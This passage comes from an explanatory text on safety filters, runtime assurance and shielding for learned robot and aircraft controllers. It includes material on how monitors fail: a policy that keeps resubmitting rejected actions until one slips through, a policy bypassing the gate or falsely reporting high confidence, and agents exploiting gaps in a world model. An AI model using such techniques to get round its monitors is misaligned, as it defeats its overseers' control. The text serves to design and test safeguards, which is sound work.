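and subject to the limits of the motors. For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on u. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

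In the braking example, let d be the distance to the chair and u the robot's acceleration, between −1 and 1 m/s². If we ignore reaction time, the robot can stop in time whenever v² ≤ 2d, so a suitable function is h = 2d − v². Its rate of change is −2v(1 + u). At 0.5 m/s and 0.3 metres from the chair, h is 0.35. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter reduces this to 0.75 m/s² when k = 5, and makes the robot brake at 0.65 m/s² when k = 1. The filter intervenes early and gradually when k is small, but a large k delays the braking and makes it harder.

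The filter needs an h for which, in every state of the safe set, some available action satisfies the condition. The distance itself, h = d, doesn't work because dh/dt = −v does not contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust. The function h = 4d − v² would work for a robot that can brake at 2 m/s², but ours would reach states in which no available action satisfies the condition.

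### Why the safe set is hard to compute

Reachability analysis computes the safe set from a model of the system. For every state x, it asks how small the safety margin (for example, the distance to the nearest obstacle) will ever get if the robot acts as well as it can from now on:

V(x) = max over control strategies of the smallest margin at any later time

The safe set consists of the states where V(x) ≥ 0. V solves a differential equation called a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and the usual method is to compute V at each point of a grid over the state space.

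The braking example has two state variables, distance and speed. With 100 values for each, the grid has 10,000 points. A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have at least 10²⁴ points. Adding the cup, the furniture and the dog would make it larger still.

Barrier functions have this problem too. Solving the quadratic program takes little computation, but someone first has to find h and show that a suitable action exists in every state of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues note that software can search for such functions automatically if the dynamics are polynomial, but that the search takes a moderate to high amount of computation. The safe sets these methods find may also be much smaller than the largest possible one, in which case the filter intervenes unnecessarily.

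The monitor can avoid computing the whole set by checking only the predicted next state. It simulates the fallback controller from that state and admits the action if the simulated run breaks no rule for T seconds and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still away from obstacles. Each check takes one simulation, and if someone moves the furniture, the monitor only needs the new positions. However, prediction errors tend to grow with T, and the monitor rejects actions from which some other fallback could have recovered.

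*SAFTER* (2026) trained a navigation policy together with a filter of this kind. In simulation on the training maps, 99.7% of runs succeeded with the filter on and 95.1% with it off. The policy had apparently learned much, but not all, of what the filter enforces.

A neural network can also learn V from experience. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) does this for a robot hand, and *FAITH* (2026) does it for a humanoid with 29 joints, far too many for a grid. When someone pushed the humanoid lightly, it regained its balance while avoiding nearby boxes, and the same controller can make it fall away from them. But a learned V can be wrong, so someone needs to check the filter too, and *FAITH* offers no formal guarantee. Its hardware tests were demonstrations without failure statistics.

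### Tests on aircraft

Runtime assurance is particularly attractive in aviation because neural networks are hard to certify. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) that developers of safety-critical flight software have to show that it does what the requirements call for and nothing else, and that they can't do this for a neural network by tracing its code back to the requirements. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) adds that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, partly because they may continue to learn.

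The standards organisation ASTM first published its runtime assurance standard, F3269, in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes a safety monitor, a switch, a recovery function that takes over, and an input manager that handles the data. These parts must meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment, but the function they guard does not have to. One stated aim is to let developers upgrade that function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

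*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports an early demonstration, based on the 2017 version, with a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images so that the aircraft could steer along it. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector chose the most reliable estimate. It normally used GPS, switched to image processing when GPS failed or became less accurate, and used inertial sensors as a last resort. Another component used the chosen estimate to command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

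To test this, the team used networks it had deliberately trained badly. One had learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Software had used formal specifications to generate the selector and the component that gave the orders, along with proofs that both were correct. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later project on collision avoidance in which the team again included an intentionally defective network.

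Cofer also questioned whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network, as the whole approach requires. They could for taxiing, partly because GPS can locate an aircraft without interpreting images. A monitor that has to recognise a dog behind a sofa has no similar way to avoid interpreting images, and may need a neural network of its own.

More recently, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on a modified F-16 during five flights in September 2024. The filter blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude:

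u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback, with λ = e^(−βh) inside the safe set

The pilot has control deep inside the safe set, where h is large and λ is close to 0, and the fallback has control at the boundary, where h is 0 and λ is 1. The filter obtains h by simulating the fallback manoeuvre. Unlike many barrier methods, it doesn't need the derivatives of h, which take a lot of computation for a system with many variables.

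The filter completed all 14 test points, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. It also stayed out of forbidden airspace. However, it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators were more complicated than those in the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and near the floor the filter intervened earlier than necessary.

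In those flights the untrusted controller was a human. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a learned controller, LeLaR, that turned a small satellite in orbit, with an independent monitor designed to stop it if it exceeded set limits. The monitor never intervened in the reported experiments, which is a good result for the controller but means the flight did not test whether the monitor would have stopped it.

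### When the policy can try again

So far, the learned controller has proposed one action per step. Many planners instead generate a batch of candidates and use the first that passes the check, and an agent can respond to a rejection by proposing another action, as Ray's software agents could. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can defeat a check that seems reliable.

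Suppose a test passes any given bad action 5% of the time, and a policy, malicious or not, keeps submitting bad actions until one passes. If the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k bad actions passes is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. If the errors always occur together, retrying makes no difference and the probability stays at 0.05. If they never coincide, the probability reaches 0.50 after 10 tries and 1 after 20.

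The remedy is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once. An action is viable if the safety rule still holds after it and the fallback can still take over, which is the Simplex condition. At each step, the gate computes a set of allowed actions, and it fails if the set contains any action that is not viable. Every proposal at that step is checked against the same set, so if the gate fails at most 5% of the time, the probability that the robot carries out a nonviable action at that step is at most 5%, however many proposals the policy submits.

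According to the first part of the paper's Theorem 1, the worst-case probability, over all policies, of carrying out a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the gate fails. The gate's failure probability is an upper limit because the robot carries out a proposal only if it is in the allowed set. The worst case reaches that limit because whenever the set contains a non-viable action, some policy would pick it. The theorem covers even policies with access to the true state. So a limit that holds for every policy requires certifying the whole set. A non-viable action doesn't always cause an accident, since the robot may be lucky.

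The second part extends the guarantee to a run of T steps. Combined with a further result on uncertain state estimates, it gives

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σε_t + η

- Γ limits the probability that the true state is ever outside the range that the robot's state estimator reports.
- ε_t limits the probability that, at step t, the gate allows an action that is not viable for every state in that range.
- η limits the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as planned.

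A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so even if each ε_t is one in a million, the ε_t terms add up to 0.036. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation that excludes any action that isn't viable for the whole range. Every ε_t is then zero and the bound is Γ + η. If the sensors place the chair between 0.25 and 0.35 metres away, the gate has to use 0.25 metres, which lowers the robot's top speed from 0.68 to 0.61 m/s. With this kind of gate, poorer sensors make the robot slower rather than less safe, as long as the range covers the sensors' actual error.

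All three limits have to hold for every policy, which is a strong assumption. If engineers measured the estimator's errors only while last month's policy controlled the robot, Γ may be wrong for a new policy that takes the robot into darker rooms. The policy must also be unable to bypass the gate. It must not have direct access to the motors, and the gate must not relax its check based on unverified reports from the policy. For example, a gate that waives the check whenever the policy reports high confidence gives no protection against a policy that always reports high confidence.

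Simplex and barrier-function filters are special cases of this scheme. In classical Simplex, the controller makes one proposal per step, the monitor has the exact state and the switching rule is deterministic, so only η remains. The theorem doesn't provide a way to compute the viable actions, which is still difficult in high dimensions. Another theorem in the paper limits what any gate can achieve when its sensors can't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one.

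If the assumptions hold, developers can retrain or replace the policy, even during a run, without a new safety argument. But the bound covers only safety. A robot whose new policy keeps proposing forbidden actions would spend much of its day braking in the hallway instead of delivering tea.

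## Can an agent be kept safe while it explores?

A robot that is still exploring often proposes unsafe actions, and many learning algorithms begin by choosing actions almost at random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of exploration on six simulated tasks, including a maze with traps. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. Across the six tasks, a learning agent averaged 3,153 violations in 5,000 training episodes (attempts at a task) and still committed 1,023 after training.

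### Why penalties and cost limits come too late

In some of those tasks, the agent lost 1,000 points for a violation. But a penalty affects learning only after the agent has made the mistake.

Constrained reinforcement learning treats harm separately from reward. The designer defines a cost, for instance 1 for a trip with a spill and 0 for a trip without one, and sets a limit d on its expected value:

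maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total cost, which in this example is the probability of a spill. The designer can set d to 0.001, which is easier than guessing how large a penalty has to be.

A common way to solve the problem is to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the multiplier λ sets the penalty for cost. The algorithm raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit d and lowers it while the cost is below. It measures the cost by counting spills, and the robot exceeds the limit until λ is large enough.

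Even a policy that meets the limit meets it only on average. A limit on the expected number of collisions per hour permits an hour with ten collisions if enough other hours have none. A limit on the average may be acceptable for motor wear, but not for scalding someone.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) tested two such algorithms on ten simulated control tasks. At the end of training, Constrained Policy Optimization, which applies the safety constraint at each policy update, had a 90% to 100% probability of staying safe, depending on the task. The multiplier method had zero probability of staying safe on four of the tasks.

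### A game against the environment

To prevent the first spill, the robot needs knowledge that doesn't come from its own mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed taking this knowledge from a model. The paper adapted the shield to reinforcement learning from earlier research on ordinary control software.

The model can leave out the reward and everything else that doesn't matter to safety. It lists the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. The shield's designer then treats the model as a game in which the robot picks an action and the environment picks the worst possible result. The robot wins if it never reaches an unsafe state.

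An algorithm solves this game by working backwards:

1. It marks every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. It marks every state in which, whatever the robot does, the environment has a reply that leads to a marked state.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no new states to mark.

The unmarked states form the safe set. In each of them, the robot has at least one action that keeps it in the set whatever the environment does. The shield permits all such actions and blocks the rest. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

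Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for three seconds. If the valve must stay open for one more second, 98 litres is dangerous because the tank could reach 100. With two seconds to go, 96 litres is dangerous, and with three, 94 is. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although it is not yet close to overflowing. The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

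The safe set in a Simplex architecture depends on the fallback controller that engineers supply. Solving the game to build a shield instead yields both the largest safe set the model allows and a fallback for every state in it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, taking that action creates a risk that no later choice can remove.

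As with Simplex, the guarantee covers every policy, however bad, but it depends on the model including everything that can happen. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their approach, though they consider it unavoidable.

### Where to put the shield

A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. This works well with algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent has chosen it. A post-shield is easier to add because it requires no change to the agent, but it complicates learning.

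Suppose the robot proposes a sharp turn, the post-shield substitutes a gentle one, and the robot earns a good reward. If the algorithm credits the reward to the sharp turn, the robot learns to keep proposing sharp turns. This is harmless while the shield is on, but the policy is unsafe without it. The algorithm can instead penalize the sharp turn and credit the reward to the gentle one. The robot then learns to avoid sharp turns without spilling anything, although the final policy may still contain some unsafe choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) warns that an algorithm that ignores the substitutions may fail to converge, because it updates the policy as if the policy had chosen every action.

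Replacing an action at the last moment can also leave a robot swinging back and forth at the edge of the safe set, or stuck there. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) avoid some of this by simulating several steps ahead with the shield switched on. The agent then takes the safe action that leads to the best reward. So far they have tried this only in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square.

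Proofs that a learning algorithm eventually finds the best policy still apply when a shield is added, provided the shield is fixed. Those proofs require an MDP, which has fixed probabilities. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, whose state combines the state of the environment with the state of the shield (for the tank, how long the valve has been open). Proposing a permitted action has the same results as before, and proposing a forbidden one has the results of its replacement, so the probabilities are still fixed. Any algorithm that converges on all MDPs therefore converges on this one too. It finds the best policy the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

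The proof requires that the replacements follow a fixed rule and that the agent has access to the shield's state. If someone tightens or loosens the shield during training, the proof no longer applies, though the agent may well still learn successfully.

Shielded agents often learn faster because they don't waste attempts on crashes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that delivers packages in a grid world it shares with a second drone. The shield's model assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield already handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to do this itself and earned a similar reward.

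Shields can slow learning too. Visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent learn its task, and a strict shield may keep it away from the best route.

### When the robot can't see the dog

The shields described so far work only when the exact state is known, but a robot can't determine the exact state when a dog is out of sight behind the sofa. Carr and colleagues have the shield keep a list of all the states that are possible given what the robot has done and observed. After each step, the shield adds the states that account for where the dog might have gone, then removes those that the robot's new observation rules out. It permits an action only if the robot could stay safe whichever state on the list is the true one.

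This requires knowing which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. If the specification only forbids bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality. It must include every transition that can.

In one of the six tasks, an agent with a short range of vision had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. When the shield blocked moves south and east, the agent used a step to scan the whole grid, which shortened the list of possible states and made more moves available. The grid was only six squares wide, but the model had 4,232 states.

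With the shield on, the learning agent committed no violations in any of the six tasks, during or after training. Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes:

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield was faded out by applying it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0, so the agent gradually learned to avoid the actions the shield had been blocking. Five violations might be acceptable if the shield was stricter than necessary, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

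A list of possible states doesn't distinguish a place where the dog probably is from one where it almost certainly isn't. In the task with the fast robot, the shield mostly prevented collisions that were very unlikely, and it improved the agent's reward only slightly. The problem would be worse in a crowded living room. If a child in the model can dash in any direction at any time, the robot may have no safe action.

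### Accepting a small risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, put the probabilities back into the model and let the shield permit actions whose risk is low. To do this, the shield needs the minimal risk m_h(s), which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the robot starts in s and acts as safely as it can. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. For any other state, m_0(s) = 0 and

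m_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m_(h−1)(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In one version of the shield, an action is safe if the sum for that action is at most a chosen limit ε.

Suppose the robot can squeeze between the sofa and the table, which spills the tea 4% of the time, or go around the table and cross a rug. Crossing the rug spills the tea 5% of the time at full speed and 1% at a slow speed. The minimal risk just before the rug is therefore 1%, and so is the minimal risk of going around the table if the rest of that route is safe. With a limit of 3%, the shield blocks the narrow gap and later blocks crossing the rug at full speed.

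The number of steps has to be finite because a small risk that recurs forever eventually becomes a certainty. Jansen and colleagues used ten steps, partly because errors in the model accumulate over longer periods. Their shield compares the risks of the available actions with each other instead of with a fixed limit. It blocks any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by more than a set factor, so the robot always has at least one action left.

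The shield's designers tested it on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots while ghosts chase them. A full model of the game has about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduces this to about 10¹², still far too many to check at once. They therefore analysed each situation separately, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within ten steps, and calculated the risk from each ghost on its own. This took almost six hours for the largest maze.

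In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, which had four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because the ghosts could encircle the player over more than ten steps. So a shield that looks only a short way ahead can allow every move that leads the agent into a trap.

In the second drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5% per step, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. The unshielded agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow space between buildings. With a risk limit of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. With a limit of 0, it flew around the buildings. Lower limits led to fewer crashes. The agent learned faster and earned higher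 rewards with the two shields that allowed some risk than with the strictest shield or no shield.

### A budget for risk

A shield of this kind may permit far more risk than its limit suggests. Suppose the robot has two actions, a safe one and one that spills the tea 10% of the time, and that the limit is a 10% risk over four steps. At the first step, the shield permits the risky action, because the robot could choose the safe one from then on and the total risk would be exactly 0.1. If nothing spills, the shield repeats the calculation at the second step and gets the same answer. A robot that takes the risky action every time has a total risk of

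1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

or more than three times the limit.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem but accepts it as a design choice. A shield that takes account of earlier risks is harder to compute, and it restricts the robot because of dangers that never materialised. Forbidding the risky action outright would work here, but in other models it could leave the robot with no permitted action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), however, points out that shields which compare risks one state at a time do not guarantee any overall level of safety, and develops shields that depend on the history of the run.

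One such shield keeps a violation budget y, the probability of a violation that the robot may still incur. After each action, every possible next state s′ gets a new budget v(s′). An unsafe state needs a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least its minimal risk. The shield permits the action if there are budgets for which

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

In the example, the budget y starts at 0.1. The risky action leads to a spill with probability 0.1, which uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the whole budget. If the tea doesn't spill, the new budget is 0 and the robot has to choose the safe action from then on. With a starting budget of 0.19, the budget after one risky action without a spill would be (0.19 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.1, enough for exactly one more. With a budget of 0.05, the robot could toss a fair coin and take the risky action only on heads.

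The expected budget never rises, and the budget is 1 once the tea has spilled, so the probability of a spill cannot exceed the starting budget.

A risk the robot has already taken still restricts what it can do next, even if it turned out well, because the limit applies to the whole trip, judged from its beginning. A robot that doesn't count its earlier risks will exceed the limit. The same problem occurs across trips if the risk budget resets for each one. With a limit of 0.001 per trip, the chance of at least one spill in 100 trips can be as high as 9.5%.

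*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a similar number to the agent's state. The method guarantees safety and the best reward achievable within the limit, but only for an MDP whose safety-relevant probabilities are known.

### Learning the probabilities

The robot's designers don't know the exact probability that tea spills on a rug. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities from data and builds the remaining uncertainty into the shield.

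Observed frequencies are the obvious way to estimate an action's risk, but they can miss rare failures. If an action causes a spill 2% of the time and the engineers try it 50 times, there is a 36% chance that they observe no spills. A shield that relied on the resulting estimate of zero risk would permit the action at every step without ever reducing the budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. They then imagine an adversary that may choose any probabilities within the intervals. The shield works as before, except that the condition on the budget has to hold for the adversary's worst choice:

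max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

The soundness theorem covers every policy that obeys this shield. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the policy violates the specification in the real MDP with at most the permitted probability. In the experiments, there was 95% confidence that all the intervals contained the true probabilities. The remaining 5% is the risk that the data were misleading from the start, in which case the shield may be wrong on every trip.

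They also prove that if the minimal risks are exact, the shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. The shield is therefore no stricter than it needs to be given the data, and as more data narrow the intervals, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe one.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it throughout, although with little data they were overcautious and earned less. In one Pacman game, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With the largest samples, the robust shields' results came close to those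 of a shield that had the true probabilities.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took their data from a simulator, which can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A model with 1,000 states and five actions would need 100 million trials, at 20,000 for each action in each state. At one trial per second, a real household robot would take more than three years and cause many spills. The method makes exploration safe in the real home only if the simulator's transition probabilities match the home's. It also needs an assumption about which transitions exist or how rare they can be, because counting alone can't rule out an event that never occurred in the data.

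*ProSh* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate the lowest achievable risk instead of using a model of the probabilities. Its guarantee depends on the network's accuracy, which is a particular problem early in training. Its theory mainly covers deterministic environments.

### Learning how a body moves

All of these shields use a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Goodall's recovery-based shield works with continuous quantities and learns the robot's dynamics as it goes. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each result as a bell curve, which is wider where the model has less data.

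Like a Simplex monitor that simulates its fallback controller, the shield predicts what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then followed a backup policy for N steps. Its prediction is a series of regions, one per step, each meant to contain the true state with high probability. All the regions must avoid forbidden states, and the last must lie within a set where the backup is known to keep the robot safe indefinitely.

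The risks of the individual steps add up. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Goodall allowed a risk of 0.0001 per step, and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout was 90%. The guarantee assumes that the backup works as stated, that the Gaussian process is as accurate as it appears, and that bell curves describe the uncertainty well.

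At the end of training, the shielded agent stayed safe in all test episodes on all ten tasks. Some violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its own errors. The method therefore doesn't reliably prevent violations when the agent has the least data, which is a serious gap for a robot that starts learning among people.

Shielding also reduced the reward on some tasks. When the goal was to balance a pole on a cart while moving at a set speed, the shielded agent scored about 31, while the two constrained algorithms scored 152 and 171 but sometimes let the pole fall. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot, which collected exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright. The backup was a simple linear controller that could recover only from a small set of states, and Goodall regards finding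 larger sets for complex robots as an open problem.

### When the floor changes

A shield with an accurate model of a dry floor can be wrong once the floor is wet. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield designed for changes that the robot can't observe directly, such as different friction or mass.

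The shield uses a set of neural networks trained in advance, each representing one component of how the robot might move. It predicts movement under the current conditions with a weighted sum of these components. As the robot moves, a quick calculation finds the weights that best fit its recent movements, so neither the policy nor the networks need retraining. The shield then samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and subtracts a margin for error from its safety score. It sets the margin by conformal prediction, a method that uses the sizes of past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, for example, the basic version uses the second-largest error. The robot takes one of the actions with the best safety scores, or the least bad action if none passes.

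The guarantee limits the long-run share of steps that are unsafe:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin, and ε accounts for steps at which the shield doesn't find a safe action. Even if ε is zero, δ = 0.02 permits 720 unsafe steps an hour for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. This is a much weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of any violation during a trip.

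In the tests, two kinds of simulated robots navigated around obstacles, pressed buttons, pushed objects and drove in circles. During training, gravity, friction, mass and two other quantities varied between 0.3 and 1.7. For the final tests, Kwon and colleagues used values outside that range, as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, and added more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term costs. The combination balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true values of the hidden quantities. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute.

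The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so unlike a safe set, it doesn't establish that the robot will still have a safe action afterwards. The networks learned from 1,000 episodes recorded in the simulator, and the tests did not include a physical robot. The weights come from the robot's own movements, so the robot can detect a wet patch only by driving onto it, and its first steps there rely on what it learned on the dry floor.

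## Can a changed policy be checked before it is used?

After a week of practice, the household robot's developers have a new policy, π₄, and a record of what happened under the old one, π₃. They could install π₄ immediately and rely on a shield to block its unsafe actions one by one, or they could first examine π₄ as a whole and keep π₃ if π₄ fails. The second approach takes no computing time while the robot is moving, but the developers have to repeat the check after every update.

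### No worse than the old policy

A modest requirement for π₄ is that it earns at least as much reward as π₃. The developers can't calculate the two policies' rewards exactly, because they don't know the true probabilities in the robot's MDP. In safe policy improvement, they keep every model consistent with the data and accept π₄ only if it is no worse than π₃ in all of them. If the true model is among these, π₄ is no worse in reality either.

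The test compares the two policies within one model at a time. Suppose that only two models, A and B, fit the data, and that the new policy could pass the sofa on the left or on the right:

| Policy | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| old policy | 2 | 1 |
| new policy, left | 3 | 1 |
| new policy, right | 2 | 2 |
| new policy, coin toss between left and right | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both routes pass, because neither is worse than the old policy in either model. A cruder test compares the new policy's lowest score with the old policy's highest. It would reject the left route, since 1 is less than 2, and it would even reject the old policy as a replacement for itself. The coin toss gains 0.5 in both models, while neither route alone guarantees any gain. These numbers come from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), which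 uses them to show that the best safe update may have to be random. The paper also proves that finding the best update is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Its approximation assumes that the results of the old policy's actions are known, which is sensible if that policy collected the data.

Data can mislead, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability:

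P(ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_old) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is the expected total reward, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the previous step's. The developers choose ζ, the loss they will tolerate, and δ, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an accepted policy isn't necessarily an improvement, because ζ allows some loss.

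The guarantee needs a huge amount of data. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derive the number of times that each action must appear in the data for each state:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ)

V is the highest value a policy can have, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 21 million. An earlier formula gives about 100 million because it grows linearly with the number of states rather than logarithmically. A second, tighter bound in the same paper still requires more than 10 million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need over eleven days to repeat one action in one state that many times.

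A method called SPIBB lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the data contain enough samples, and follows the old policy elsewhere, so it doesn't need good data everywhere. In practice, developers set the required number of samples far below what the formal guarantee demands. Wienhöft and colleagues did this on three benchmarks with 25 to 376 states, running each experiment 1,000 times. An ordinary learning method often performed well on average, but at several data set sizes its worst runs fell well below the old policy. SPIBB was much more reliable, so following the old policy where data are scarce seems a good rule even without the guarantee.

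A simpler option is to test a single candidate on fresh data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) holds out part of the data to test whether the new policy beats the old one, and keeps the old policy if the evidence is too weak. In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, it wrongly adopted a new policy at most 5% of the time. But it deals with one-off decisions, and an errand consists of thousands that affect one another.

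### When an improvement is more dangerous

In safe policy improvement, a new policy is "safe" if it earns at least as much reward as the old one. When the penalty for failure was low, the robot's fast policy for carrying tea earned more reward than the slow one, although it spilled twenty times as often. Even a perfect test of this kind of safety would therefore approve a switch from the slow policy to the fast one.

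The developers could run a second test in which the only reward is −1 for a spill. But if the old policy spills on 0.1% of trips, a tolerance ζ of 0.1 would allow a new policy that spills on 10% of them. Reducing ζ to 0.001 requires 10,000 times as much data.

Tolerated losses also add up. Ten updates, each with ζ = 0.1, could lose a total of 1, the most any policy can earn in the example above. Comparing every new policy with one fixed baseline prevents this drift, but misleading data is still a risk at each update.

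### Small steps for large networks

Counting samples doesn't work when the state is a camera image, because the robot never receives exactly the same image twice. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) instead limits how much the policy may change in one update. For every state and action, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is a number between 1 and 2. If C is 1.1, an action the robot used to choose 20% of the time must stay between 18% and 22%. An action it never chose remains excluded.

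The limit is there because a world model is reliable only where the agent has been. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region the agent has hardly visited, but the true reward there is negative. The best policy according to the model goes straight to that region, much like the delivery agent that found the forklift shortcut. After a small step, the new policy still spends most of its time where the model has data.

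The main theorem has the form

real improvement ≥ improvement predicted by the world model − E

The error term E depends on how well the model predicts rewards and next states, on average, in the situations that the old policy encounters. Developers can estimate this accuracy from the robot's own data. E also grows with the length of an episode and the size of the step, and the ratio of new to old probability has to stay below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise from 20% to only about 20.2%.

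Even then, the bound can be very loose. Suppose episodes last 200 steps on average, no probability rises by more than 0.5%, and the model predicts next states perfectly but its reward predictions are off by 0.001 on average. E is then about 60, although a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth only 100. An update that small is unlikely to have a predicted gain of 60.

Large updates can also fail because the network has learned to treat two situations as one. If a robot always turns gently, a full cup and a half-full cup give the same result, so the network may not represent the difference. If it doesn't, a new policy that turns sharply with half-full cups will also turn sharply with full ones. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze where this kind of failure can occur. A standard algorithm, PPO, merged the two critical positions and reached a return of about 4.8, while their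 algorithm distinguished them and reached about 8.

That algorithm, also called DeepSPI, removes the incentive to exceed the limit, as PPO does, but doesn't strictly enforce it. Across 57 Atari games with some randomness in the controls, it scored higher overall than both standard PPO and PPO with a world model added. A variant that learned its policy from runs simulated by the world model scored lower. These results support small steps as a training method, but the experiments did not use the bound to accept or reject individual updates.

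### Learning a proof along with the policy

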